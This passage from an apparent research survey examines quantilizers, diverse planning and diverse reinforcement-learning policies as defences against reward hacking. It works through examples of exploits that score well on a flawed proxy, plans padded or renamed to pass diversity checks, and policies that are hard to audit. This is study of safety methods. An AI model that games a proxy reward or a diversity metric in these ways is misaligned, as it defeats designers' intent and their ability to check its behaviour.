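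*P*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* + *t*.

The extra term does not shrink for rare plans. If people do something disastrous once in a million attempts, an exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000. If *t* is 0.001, the network may do it 11 times in 10,000. A developer who tested such a network 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Language models can miss a stated distribution by far more than that. *Sample What You Say* (2026) compares the distributions that a model should sample from with the probabilities it actually gives each outcome. Over 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes each, the median distance was 0.37, even though the model knew the target. Asking the model to write out its probabilities did not help, and the median distance was then 0.71. Training removed 36% of the excess distance on five families of distributions that the model had not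 trained on. Another training method fitted the training targets more closely but lowered the model's scores by 10 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 23 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

The random choice should therefore happen outside the network where possible. A program can draw many answers from a language model, score them, and pick among the best with an ordinary random number generator. The network then only supplies the candidates, and the cap holds relative to the distribution they come from.

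### Is training a quantilizer still an open problem?

An author of an essay on risk-averse AIs from the research organization Forethought told a reader that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks that building one from a language model "really shouldn't be hard" now, but expects it to perform too poorly to be useful. These views are compatible because the commenter's method selects among samples each time the system runs, without needing a network trained to do the selecting.

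However, sampling takes a lot of computation. Choosing the best of about 1,000 answers provides only ten bits of selection, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. A commenter there proposes training a second model on the filtered answers. Carey did much the same with human attempts, but this approach brings back the approximation error.

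The most direct recent attempt is a project led by Benjamin Kolb at the 2025 AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteer teams do research. Kolb's proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, starts from a common method for training language models, which maximizes reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy. In its exact solution, a plan with score *r* gets its reference probability times e^(*r*/α), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where α is the strength of the penalty. Kolb replaces the exponential with a smooth threshold,

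weight = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r* − β)/α)),

which is near 0 for scores well below β and near 1 for scores well above it. As α shrinks, this becomes a quantilizer that accepts every plan scoring at least β. In effect, training caps the return at about β.

The difference is large for a rare exploit. Suppose α is 1, nearly all plans score 5, and an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion scores 40. Under the exponential rule, the exploit is more than a million times as likely to be chosen as all the other plans combined. With a smooth threshold at 5, its chance of being chosen is about two in a billion.

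*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) reports that the team's versions of quantilization outperformed the KL-penalty method in both tests, one in ordinary reinforcement learning and one with language models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the summary gives no figures and the team had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy, so it tried only one of each kind.

Chance in the environment causes a further problem, which Kolb discusses in the proposal. Taylor's quantilizer ranks policies by their expected score, but a practical method often ranks single attempts, some of which score well only through luck. Suppose 500 people take a sure 50 points and another 500 gamble on a 10% chance of 100. The top 5% of attempts are the 50 winning gambles. A network that imitates them always gambles and averages 10 points, while the whole group averaged 30. Kolb's method would use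 an existing algorithm's correction for this risk-seeking, though Kolb says further adjustments would be ideal.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) comes close to quantilizing without presenting itself as a safety method. It replaces each answer's reward with its rank among the reference model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combined with a KL penalty of strength β, this limits the density ratio of the ideal policy to

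1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))),

which is almost exactly 10 when β is 0.1, the same as the cap for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. An exploit with an enormous raw reward gains nothing from its size, because its rank cannot exceed 1. Whether a trained model stays within the limit depends on how near training gets to the ideal policy. Another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* observes that standard algorithms such as PPO seem to have difficulty reaching the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

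## Classical planners that must return dissimilar plans

A quantilizer picks a plan at random but doesn't require the plans it picks from to differ. Researchers in automated planning have worked on that requirement for more than two decades, building programs that find several dissimilar plans for one task, usually so that a person can choose among them. These programs search for plans instead of drawing them from a trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's cap on the probability of rare plans does not apply. Choosing at random from such a program's list could protect only against harms that some plans on the list avoid, so the protection depends heavily on how the program measures differences between plans.

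A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The proxy score is the plan's cost, which is the sum of the costs of its actions, and lower is better.

### A choice for a person and a choice by lot

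Planners are usually asked for several plans because they don't know what the user prefers. A business traveler may care far more about a short flight than a cheap one without having said so. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, therefore have the planner offer a short list, in the hope that the user will like one. They assume that the more two plans differ in their actions or effects, the less likely the user is to find them equally good. A varied list is then more likely to include a plan the user likes.

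They illustrate this with five plans. Two share first place, two are in the middle and one is last. The planner shows the user two of the five. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, shows what happens if the choice is made by lottery.

| Plans on the list | Chance that the list includes a best plan | Chance that a lottery picks a best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good plans | 1/2 | 1/2 |
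| Two plans of different quality | 3/4 | 3/8 |

A person benefits from the varied list because they can recognize the better plan. A lottery can't, and in this example it does worse with the varied list. Variety might still protect a lottery against a hidden defect, which is less likely to affect every plan if the plans differ. Nguyen and colleagues mention a web service with a similar aim, which keeps several ways of combining other services so that the combinations are unlikely to fail together. But that system can switch to another plan after a failure, whereas a lottery commits to one plan in advance.

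### The formal tasks

In the basic task, the program receives a number *k* and a distance *d*, and has to find *k* plans such that

δ(*p*, *p*′) ≥ *d* for every pair of plans on the list.

Here δ is a diversity metric that runs from 0 for identical plans to 1 for completely different ones. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, set out a family of related tasks. One of them adds a limit on cost:

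cost(*p*) ≤ *c* for every plan on the list.

With this limit, the task matches the first three steps of the recipe for choosing at random among dissimilar plans and lacks only the random choice. Most of the planners that Katz and Sohrabi classify return *k* plans and try to make them varied, but guarantee neither a minimum distance between plans nor a maximum cost.

Some programs select for a high average distance between plans instead of a high minimum. IBM's *diversescore*, a public tool for scoring sets of plans, offers both options. An average can hide copies. If a list contains three copies of one plan and two copies of another that has nothing in common with it, six of the ten pairs are at distance 1, so the average is 0.6 even though the minimum is 0.

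The number of plans also matters, because each plan has a one-in-two chance of being executed in a lottery between two, compared with one in five in a lottery among five. *Polyscene* (2026), which treats scenario planning as a search for dissimilar narratives, asks for at most *k* plans rather than exactly *k*. That is reasonable for someone who wants to read the scenarios, but it could leave too few plans for a lottery to keep each one's chance low.

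### Five measures applied to one delivery

Suppose a truck has to take a parcel from a depot to a shop across a river. It can use a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is too weak for trucks, but the planner's model leaves this out. In the bridge plan, Ann loads the parcel, drives to the bridge, drives on to the shop and unloads. Consider three alternatives:

- The padded plan does the same, then drives from the shop to a garage and back, and to a filling station and back.
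- The renamed plan is the bridge plan with Bob as the driver. The name of every action includes the driver, but the driver makes no difference to anything in the model.
- The tunnel plan has Ann drive through the tunnel instead.

Only the tunnel plan avoids the danger. The table shows how far each alternative is from the bridge plan by five metrics.

| Metric | Padded plan | Renamed plan | Tunnel plan |
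|---|---|---|---|
| Action-set distance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Causal-link distance | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| State distance | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Landmark distance | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Compression distance (rough count) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Action-set distance compares the sets of actions *A* and *A*′ in the two plans:

δ = 1 − |*A* ∩ *A*′| / |*A* ∪ *A*′|.

The bridge plan and the padded plan share four actions out of eight, so their distance is 0.5. The metric does not depend on the order of the actions or on what they achieve.

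Causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to another action that needs that fact, as when loading the parcel makes unloading possible. The bridge plan has seven causal links, and the pointless drives add four, so the distance is 4/11. The metric reflects how actions depend on one another, but it also counts links between actions that contribute nothing to the goal.

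State distance compares the states, or sets of facts, that the two plans reach after each step. The difference between states *s* and *s*′ is 1 − |*s* ∩ *s*′| / |*s* ∪ *s*′|. The metric averages these differences over the steps of the longer plan, counting each step that the shorter plan lacks as 1. It does not depend on which actions produced the states, and it is very sensitive to timing. If the garage and the filling station were next to the depot and Ann made the pointless trips first, the two plans would be out of step throughout, and their distance would be 1.

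Landmark distance comes from Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*. A landmark is something that every plan must make true at some point, and it may consist of several alternatives. Here every plan must put the truck either on the bridge or in the tunnel. For each landmark with alternatives, let φ(*p*) be the alternatives that plan *p* makes true. The distance is the average over these landmarks of

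|φ(*p*) △ φ(*p*′)| / |φ(*p*) ∪ φ(*p*′)|,

where △ picks out the alternatives that only one of the plans makes true. This metric leaves out everything that isn't a landmark.

Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, observe that earlier metrics can give inconsistent results on the same plans, as the table confirms. They propose measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other. Normalized compression distance approximates this with a compression program:

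max{*C*(*x* | *y*), *C*(*y* | *x*)} / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

*C*(*x*) is the compressed length of plan *x*, and *C*(*x* | *y*) is the extra length needed for *x* once *y* is available. Real compression programs are unreliable on texts this short, so the table uses a rough count of one unit for spelling out an action and one unit for an instruction to replace one word with another. "Replace Ann with Bob" is then as short as "replace bridge with tunnel", so the metric doesn't distinguish a trivial change from an important one of the same length.

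### Padding, renaming and reordering

Padding means adding irrelevant steps to a plan so that a diversity metric counts it as new. Adding *m* new actions to a plan with *n* distinct actions gives an action-set distance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) from the original. Adding four irrelevant actions to a four-action plan gives 0.5, the highest of the three thresholds that Katz and Sohrabi tested. If the list contains copies of that plan, each padded with different actions, two extra actions per copy are enough to reach 0.5, because any two copies then share four of the eight actions they contain between them. A planner could therefore return five plans that all make the same delivery across the same bridge.

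With a threshold of 0.5, the bridge, padded and renamed plans make an acceptable list of three, and a lottery among them always uses the bridge. A planner that maximizes the smallest distance between plans does slightly better. It returns the padded, renamed and tunnel plans, whose smallest distance is 0.8. Replacing the padded plan with the plain bridge plan would lower this to 0.67, so maximizing the smallest distance favors padding even when no threshold requires it.

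Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, pointed out that if the metric counts the actions that the plans do not share, a plan can keep increasing its distance from the others by having a truck drive back and forth between two places forever. There may therefore be no most diverse set of plans. They also saw a milder form of this problem in practice, when their own planner padded plans with actions that only added distance.

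Renaming is just as easy in ordinary planning problems. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for moving crates that are the same except that one uses truck 0 and the other uses truck 1. Their action-set distance is 0.75. Two other plans contain the same actions but deliver the crates in a different order, and their action-set distance is 0. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the first pair essentially the same and the second pair different, the opposite of what the metric implies. Their alternative metric compares when each plan achieves each part of the goal, and gives the first pair a distance of 0.

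Whether the order of actions matters depends on the task. Katz and Sohrabi's planner rules out reorderings of plans it has already found, because most reorderings are of little interest. But airing a room before lighting a gas heater is much safer than lighting the heater first, even though both plans contain the same two actions.

### Diversity-guided search and random walks

In *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) measured how often planners return copies and padded plans. They gave each planner up to 10 hours and 4 GB of memory to find up to 1,000 plans for each problem, drawn from five standard collections. They used two new measures. Uniqueness counts the plans that remain after removing padded and reordered versions of other plans. Parsimony is the length of the shortest plan that uses only a given plan's actions, divided by the length of the given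 plan. A plan with no wasted steps has a parsimony of 1, and the padded delivery plan has 0.5.

The table shows the results for Depot, a set of problems about moving and stacking crates with trucks and hoists. A\* is a standard search algorithm. LPG-d, a planner by Nguyen and colleagues, repairs a draft plan by adding and removing actions, penalizing changes that make the plan more like an earlier one.

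| Planner | Problems solved | Plans returned | Unique plans | Median parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* guided by action distance | 8 | 1,848 | 54 | 1.00 |
| A\* that avoids steps from earlier plans | 8 | 2,263 | 246 | 1.00 |
| Random walks | 12 | 4,517 | 3,181 | 0.75 |
| LPG-d | 22 | 18,038 | 17,991 | 0.44 |

Only 3% of the plans from the diversity-guided A\* search were unique. Most of its plans had no wasted steps, so the main problem must have been copies and reorderings. Nearly all of LPG-d's plans were unique, but a typical one was more than twice as long as necessary. The uniqueness test removes a plan only if it contains all the actions of another plan in the set, so it can keep long plans whose unnecessary actions differ.

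The comparison is not entirely even, because LPG-d, unlike the other planners, discards duplicates while it searches, and the planners solved different numbers of problems. Roberts and colleagues also blame the guided A\* search's use of a single weighted sum of distance and estimated remaining work, in which either could far outweigh the other. They built a version of A\* that kept separate queues for cost and diversity, preferred short plans and avoided steps from earlier plans. It found 699 unique plans in Depot, with a median parsimony of 1.

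The random walks are the most interesting result for a proposal that relies on chance. They chose actions without regard to cost or diversity, yet in four of the five collections their first ten unique plans were more varied than those of the A\* planners, which searched for variety but were badly designed for it. The random plans also tended to be longer, and in a collection of transport problems they had the worst costs.

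Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse with a different planner and a different kind of randomness. When they enforced a minimum distance, their plans were about four times as far apart in actions as plans from a solver that made random choices. Roberts and colleagues suspect that needless actions account for some of the advantage of guided search in that work. Katz and Sohrabi's results are consistent with this suspicion. For lists of 100 plans, raising the required distance from 0.15 to 0.5 cut the number of problems their planner solved from 569 to 213, but LPG-d's total fell only from 532 to 433. Their planner had to choose from a limited pool of plans it had already found, while LPG-d could keep changing plans until they were far enough apart, possibly by padding them with needless actions.

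### Whether different plans have different results

These studies compare the plans themselves. Coman and Muñoz-Avila also ran plans in the strategy game *Wargus* and recorded the scores. They generated sets of four plans using three methods: random choices during the search, action distance, and a metric based only on whether the attacking armies used different types of unit. Each method produced three sets for each of five scenarios.

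| How the planner varied the plans | Average number of different scores among four plans |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 1.1 |
| Action distance | 2.3 |
| Type of attacking unit | 3.2 |

With random choices, all four plans usually had the same score, so picking among them by lottery would usually not have affected the score. The third method did best because someone who knew the game had chosen a feature that affects the result. Units differ in their strengths, and losing them carries different penalties. This is good evidence that action distance can miss what matters, though it comes from a small map and a single measure of the outcome.

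### Removing padded plans

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the difference between two plans sometimes came almost entirely from one of them, which had many more actions. They tested a rule that each plan must contribute at least a fixed share, such as half, of the required distance. This rule excludes the padded delivery plan, because the plain bridge plan contributes nothing to the difference. But if two copies of the bridge plan each have their own two irrelevant actions, each copy contributes 0.25, which is exactly half of a required distance of 0.5, so the pair is allowed.

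Parsimony detects this kind of padding, but it can be slow to calculate. In the worst case, checking one plan for wasted steps is as hard as planning, and Roberts and colleagues allowed up to two hours per plan. Parsimony also doesn't detect renaming, since Bob's delivery has no wasted steps.

Parsimony also has a drawback for safety, because a step counts as wasted if the goal in the model doesn't require it. Checking that the parcel is secure and asking whether the bridge can bear a truck would both count as wasted. A planner that prefers parsimonious plans will therefore drop precautions whose purpose is missing from the model, even though they add to a plan's true value.

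### Landmarks

Bryce's planner, DLAMA, starts from the landmarks instead of comparing finished plans. It selects one alternative from each landmark, making each set of alternatives as different as possible from earlier sets. An ordinary planner then finds a plan that includes the selected alternatives. In the delivery example, DLAMA would search for one plan that puts the truck on the bridge and one that puts it in the tunnel.

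In one test, Bryce had each planner find four plans on road networks with dead-end side roads, where a planner could easily pad a plan by driving in and out of them. DLAMA's plans were the shortest and were as far apart as possible by both landmark and action-set distance. LPG-d's plans included needless trips into the side roads, and Coman and Muñoz-Avila's planner returned four identical plans. On standard competition problems, sets with a high landmark distance also had a high action-set distance, but sets with a high action-set distance often did not have a high landmark distance.

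Landmark distance is harder to exploit than action-set distance, but not by much in the delivery example. If Ann drives the empty truck to the tunnel and back before taking the parcel across the bridge, her plan makes both alternatives true. The detour adds only two actions, yet it gives her plan a landmark distance of 0.5 from the plain bridge plan. DLAMA would also accept this plan as its tunnel plan. Bryce acknowledges that a plan can include more alternatives than the planner required, and relies on the underlying planner's bias toward short plans to make this uncommon.

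DLAMA also depends on which landmarks it finds. In another of Bryce's road networks, different roads led to the same junction, but the landmark finder did not identify them as alternatives, so plans that used different roads had a distance of 0. But if the model recorded which truck held the parcel, the choice of truck could become a landmark with alternatives, and an unimportant swap of trucks would count as a real difference.

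### Limits on cost

A limit on plan cost directly restricts padding. *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2022) finds all the plans within a cost limit, counting reorderings of the same actions as one plan, and then selects *k* that are far enough apart. Katz and colleagues tested limits from 1 to 1.2 times the cost of the cheapest plan.

How much padding a limit leaves room for is easy to calculate. Suppose every action costs 1 and the limit is *b* times the cheapest cost. Two copies of the cheapest plan, each with its own padding, can be at most

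2(*b* − 1)/(2*b* − 1)

apart by action-set distance.

| Cost limit, relative to the cheapest plan | Greatest distance from padding alone |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.09 |
| 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1.20 | 0.29 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 |

Katz and colleagues required a distance of 0.15 in their main comparison, so limits of 1.1 and 1.2 still allowed padded copies of longer plans. Zero-cost actions are another loophole, because a planner can add any number of them. For one of their tasks, Katz and colleagues had to restrict how often a plan may return to the same state, since otherwise there might be infinitely many acceptable plans and no most diverse set. Renaming also adds no cost, so a cost limit does not affect it.

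A tight limit conflicts with the safety proposal, which needs to admit ordinary plans as well as the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an exploit takes 6 actions and honest plans take 10. A limit of 1.2 allows only 7 actions, so every plan on the list is a version of the exploit. Admitting the honest plans requires a limit of about 1.67, but then each copy of the exploit can include four irrelevant actions of its own. This puts the copies 0.57 apart, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. With this metric, no cost limit admits the honest plans and keeps out the padded exploits.

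Sometimes there aren't enough dissimilar plans within the cost limit. Deciding whether a collection of plans contains *k* that are far enough apart is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The best planner at each cost limit took up to half an hour per problem, and for between 564 and 631 of 1,192 problems it either found five suitable plans or proved that no such five existed. A safety system would need a rule for when there are too few plans, since lowering the required distance or raising the cost limit changes the protection.

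### Describing plans by their behavior

*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans by their features instead of measuring the distance between them. The designer names the features that matter and lists their possible values. For a team of planetary rovers, the features might be the order in which they collect samples and the number of rovers in use. Each combination of values is a behavior. The planner finds a plan, works out its behavior, forbids that behavior and searches again.

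In one example, the usual metrics gave a higher score to the less varied of two sets of three rover plans. The set with only two behaviors scored 0.81 on action-set distance and 0.47 on state distance, while the set with three behaviors scored 0.55 and 0.29.

In the delivery example, a feature for how the truck crosses the river gives two behaviors, and the planner returns one plan for each. Pointless drives to the garage and a change of driver no longer make plans count as different. This works only if the designer thinks of the river crossing, and some features make padding count as a difference again. Abdelwahed and colleagues' library of ready-made features includes plan length, so if a designer selects it, each extra pointless action creates a new behavior. The library also includes the number of resources used, which a planner could raise by sending a second truck on an empty trip.

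Recent work has extended diverse planning beyond fixed goals and known costs. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) applies behavior planning to creative and design tasks without trying to keep costs low, so the choice of features is the main safeguard against padding. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) covers planning with simulators, including problems where the aim is a high score rather than a fixed goal. Reward hacking is a more obvious risk there, since a plan may score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The paper also describes earlier multi-agent planning work that generated several different solutions and then chose the one with the highest quality. That design uses variety to help the program maximize, which is the opposite of what the safety proposal intends.

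When the list is longer than the number of behaviors, Abdelwahed and colleagues' planner fills the remaining places with more plans from behaviors it has already used. If a list of five has one tunnel plan and four bridge plans, a lottery that gives each plan an equal chance would send the truck over the weak bridge 80% of the time. Drawing a behavior first and then a plan within it would keep this at 50%, however many bridge plans were on the list.

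## Reinforcement learning that keeps several near-optimal policies

Classical planners compare sequences of actions, so a plan can count as new because it adds needless actions or uses a different driver. In reinforcement learning, researchers often compare policies by how much time each one spends in each state, so a detour adds to the difference between two policies only in proportion to how long it takes.

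### A set of policies for a person to choose from

Because a stated objective may capture only part of what people want, *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing a few policies that score well but differ from one another, then having a person pick one.

Their measure of difference uses the occupancy ρ(*s*, *a*), the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The distance between two policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

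JSD(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ½ KL(ρ₁ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(ρ₂ ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(ρ₁ + ρ₂).

It is 0 if the policies divide their time identically, and it never exceeds 1. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar comparison to hold a policy close to a trusted one, whereas here it pushes policies apart. The program looks for the *k* policies that maximize

average reward per step + λ × average JSD over all pairs.

The reward term is linear in the occupancies, but the diversity term is not, so the Frank–Wolfe algorithm repeatedly replaces the whole objective with a linear approximation, solves that exactly and moves part of the way towards the solution. It converges to a point that no small change improves, which may not be the best set of policies. In one test it took 27 seconds and reached an average reward of 13.2, while a standard alternative took 25 minutes and reached −39.

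The main experiments used a grid of nine rooms, with 200 points for reaching the goal, −40 for hitting a wall or obstacle and −1.2 for any other step. Ghasemi and colleagues asked for six policies because there were six sensible combinations of doors. Raising λ made the policies more varied and reduced the average reward only slightly until λ reached about 8, when the reward fell sharply. By then, the best set in some trials included policies that never went to the goal.

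By a rough calculation, it can be worthwhile for a policy to give up as much as 2λ of reward per step in order to be different, because each policy contributes 1/*k* of the average reward but belongs to 2/*k* of the pairs. A route of 27 steps earns 200/27 − 1.2, or about 6.2 per step, and standing still earns −1.2. Abandoning the goal therefore loses about 7.4 per step, well below the limit of 16 at λ = 8.

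The experiments included neither a hidden preference nor a person making the choice, so they don't show how much the variety helps when the objective is incomplete. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) similarly aimed to let an expert look through several good policies, including some for a healthcare task.

An expert may struggle to tell such policies apart. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct *M* policies with equal reward, each of which behaves unusually on one branch of the environment. An auditor who checks *n* states can identify the policy in use with probability at most (*n* + 1)/*M*. With 1,000 such policies, a 90% chance of identifying the right one requires at least 899 checks. The result depends on each policy's unusual behavior being confined to one branch, and auditing is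 easy when each check reveals a lot about the policy.

### Training under a floor on reward

A floor gives more control than a weighted sum, because a policy has to score well before its difference from the others counts for anything. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train one neural network that takes a policy number as an extra input. A second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns a bonus for states that give it away:

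bonus = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*),

where *q* is the guesser's probability for policy *z* in state *s*, and *p* is its probability before seeing the state. With five equally likely policies, the bonus is 0 if the guesser does no better than chance and about 1.6 if it is certain. In the main experiments, the agent received the bonus only in episodes that scored within 10% of an ordinary agent's return.

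DOMiNO, a method by Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, maximizes diversity subject to

reward of each policy ≥ α × the highest reward.

Its diversity measure takes the average position and velocity of a robot's joints under each policy, and adds up each policy's squared distance from its nearest neighbor. If a policy's reward drops below the floor, the program gives reward more weight when training that policy. With α at 0.9, ten policies for a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, to balance on either one, and to stamp. Lowering α produced more variety. Fixed weightings worked less well and tended to produce either almost no diversity or almost no reward.

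Both programs pick one of their policies uniformly at random at the start of each training episode. The safety proposal ends with the same random choice, but in these programs it only ensures that every policy is trained.

### Changed environments

Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle in a robot's way, pushed on one of its joints or disabled some of its motors, then measured the same reward as in training. They ran each of five policies once in the new conditions and kept the best. Zahavy and colleagues ran each of ten policies ten times before choosing. Under large disturbances, the chosen policy earned 1.5 to 2.0 times as much reward as a single policy trained only for reward. Neither group tested what happens when the reward itself is wrong.

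A lottery has no such trial. Kumar and colleagues report individual scores for five policies from one training run on a simulated running robot, so we can calculate what a lottery would have scored. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Best policy after a trial | Policy that was best in training | Lottery among the five (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 | −91 |
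| 100 | −84 | −84 | −92 |
| 300 | −223 | −424 | −528 |
| 500 | −284 | −670 | −709 |
| 700 | −770 | −914 | −1,088 |
| 900 | −1,238 | −1,283 | −1,292 |

Choosing a policy at random does worse at every force than using the policy that was best in training. All of the benefit of variety in this run came from trying the policies out.

According to the theory behind the method, a large enough set of policies should include the best policy for any altered reward, provided that this policy behaves the same way in the original task and scores within the permitted margin there. A policy that does the intended task and scores nearly as well as an exploit should therefore be in the set. But the trial that would identify it requires the true reward, which designers facing reward hacking can't measure. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly specified reward also limits how predictable their agent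 is.

Adapting to a new environment may not require policies that behave differently. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studies policies that behave identically but differ internally, and finds that combining them can outperform individual policies when conditions change.

### Where to set the floor

A floor that works well against physical disturbances can fail completely against an exploit. Suppose a game like the boat race, where going in circles scores 20% more than winning, has 14 dissimilar policies with these invented scores:

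- Two exploits score 120 and 112 by circling in different places.
- Four honest policies finish the race and score 100, 98, 94 and 91.
- Eight odd policies ram other boats or drive the course backwards, and score 88, 82, 78, 74, 70, 67, 64 and 61.

The program sets its floor as a share of the top score, 120, and picks at random among all the policies that pass.

| Floor | Score needed | Exploits | Honest policies | Odd policies | Chance of an honest policy |
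|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 108 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 96 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 90 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 72 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 60 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 29% |

With the floor at 0.90, the value DOMiNO used in its robustness tests, the lottery is only between two ways of cheating. If the best exploit beats the best honest policy by a fraction *g*, the floor admits an honest policy only if it is at most 1/(1 + *g*). That limit is 0.83 for an exploit worth 20% more and 0.5 for one worth twice as much. A lower floor also admits odd policies, and a diversity requirement tends to favor them.

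The floor can also move during training. DOMiNO's first policy maximizes reward alone, and its score sets the floor for the others. If that policy finds an exploit, the floor rises. Policies that don't use the exploit may have met the old floor but miss the new one, and training then pushes them towards higher scores, perhaps through the same exploit.

Designers could avoid this by basing the floor on a trusted standard. If good human players score about 100, a floor of 90 admits the same six policies as the best row of the table, no matter how high the exploits score. The players' scores still have to be representative of what an honest policy can achieve.

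Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. They show that proxies are almost never unhackable when every stochastic policy (one that may choose actions by chance) is available. Outside trivial cases, some floor on the proxy reward will therefore exclude a better policy and keep a worse one. Non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, so a short list of policies can be safe if it contains the right ones.

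### Tree search over a simulator

Some planners have no explicit model of what actions do, only a simulator that returns the next state and a reward. In *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*, Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023) extract sets of plans from Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences, estimates each branch's value from simulated runs, and explores promising branches more often.

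At each step of a plan, the program divides the value of the chosen action by that of the best action available. The product of these ratios is the plan's quality. Small losses compound, so a plan with 12 steps, each 2% below the best, has a quality of 0.78 and falls below a floor of 0.8. The diverse version takes plans in order of quality and skips any that shares more than half its states with a plan it has already chosen.

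The test involved drones carrying medical supplies across a battlefield. The planner's simulator left out the enemy, so its score didn't account for the main danger. This makes the test closer to optimizing a flawed proxy than a test that pushes on a robot's joint. At medium to high risk, the diverse planner succeeded 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as a planner with one route.

However, the planner sent out up to five drones and counted the mission a success if at least one arrived. Suppose five routes each have an independent 20% chance of being safe. Sending a drone along every route succeeds 67% of the time, but picking one route at random succeeds only 20% of the time, the same as using a single fixed route. The enemy positions were also random, so the search did not tend to find the routes where the simulator was most wrong, whereas it would tend to find an exploit.

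When an exploit exists, the search tree may contain many versions of it and hardly any plans that don't use it, because the search concentrates on promising branches. Benke and colleagues suggest rewarding diversity during the search but leave this for future work. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* instead applies behavior planning, which doesn't depend on a tree built in advance.

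Another approach is to make a single plan robust to errors in the simulator. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) modifies tree search to allow for uncertainty about both the rewards and the effects of actions, and reports good results even when this uncertainty is large.

### Tests with a wrong reward

Two recent studies train on a flawed proxy and then measure something closer to the true value. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards. Its method, ROSA, draws *n* answers and one reward function, and counts only the best answer under that function. Repeating an answer adds nothing, but a different answer may satisfy a reward function that the first one fails. The best policy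 therefore spreads its probability over answers that different reward functions favor.

The formula for ROSA's best policy implies that spreading the choice protects against errors that judges share but reduces accuracy when their errors are scattered. Suppose eight judges each approve one answer, three of them are right, and *n* is 2. If the five wrong judges all favor the same answer, a policy that maximizes average approval is always wrong, while ROSA's best policy is right 37.5% of the time. If the five wrong judges all favor different answers, the policy that maximizes average approval is always right, while ROSA's best policy is right only 69% of the time.

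In the experiment, a small language model learned mathematics from eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and than methods that penalize disagreement among the judges. This supports using variety when the reward is doubtful, but the method needs several candidate rewards, at least one of which is right, so a designer with only one flawed score can't use it this way.

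*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a diversity requirement more directly, on a model that generates images. One proxy score measured whether text in the image was legible, and another whether the image contained the objects in the prompt. The method penalizes departures from a reference model for the images whose proxy score looks least trustworthy. It also gives extra credit to above-average images that differ from the others in their group. The table shows results with and without this diversity term. The quality score comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

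| Training | Text: proxy score | Text: quality | Objects: proxy score | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| Proxy score only | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without diversity | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO with diversity | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |

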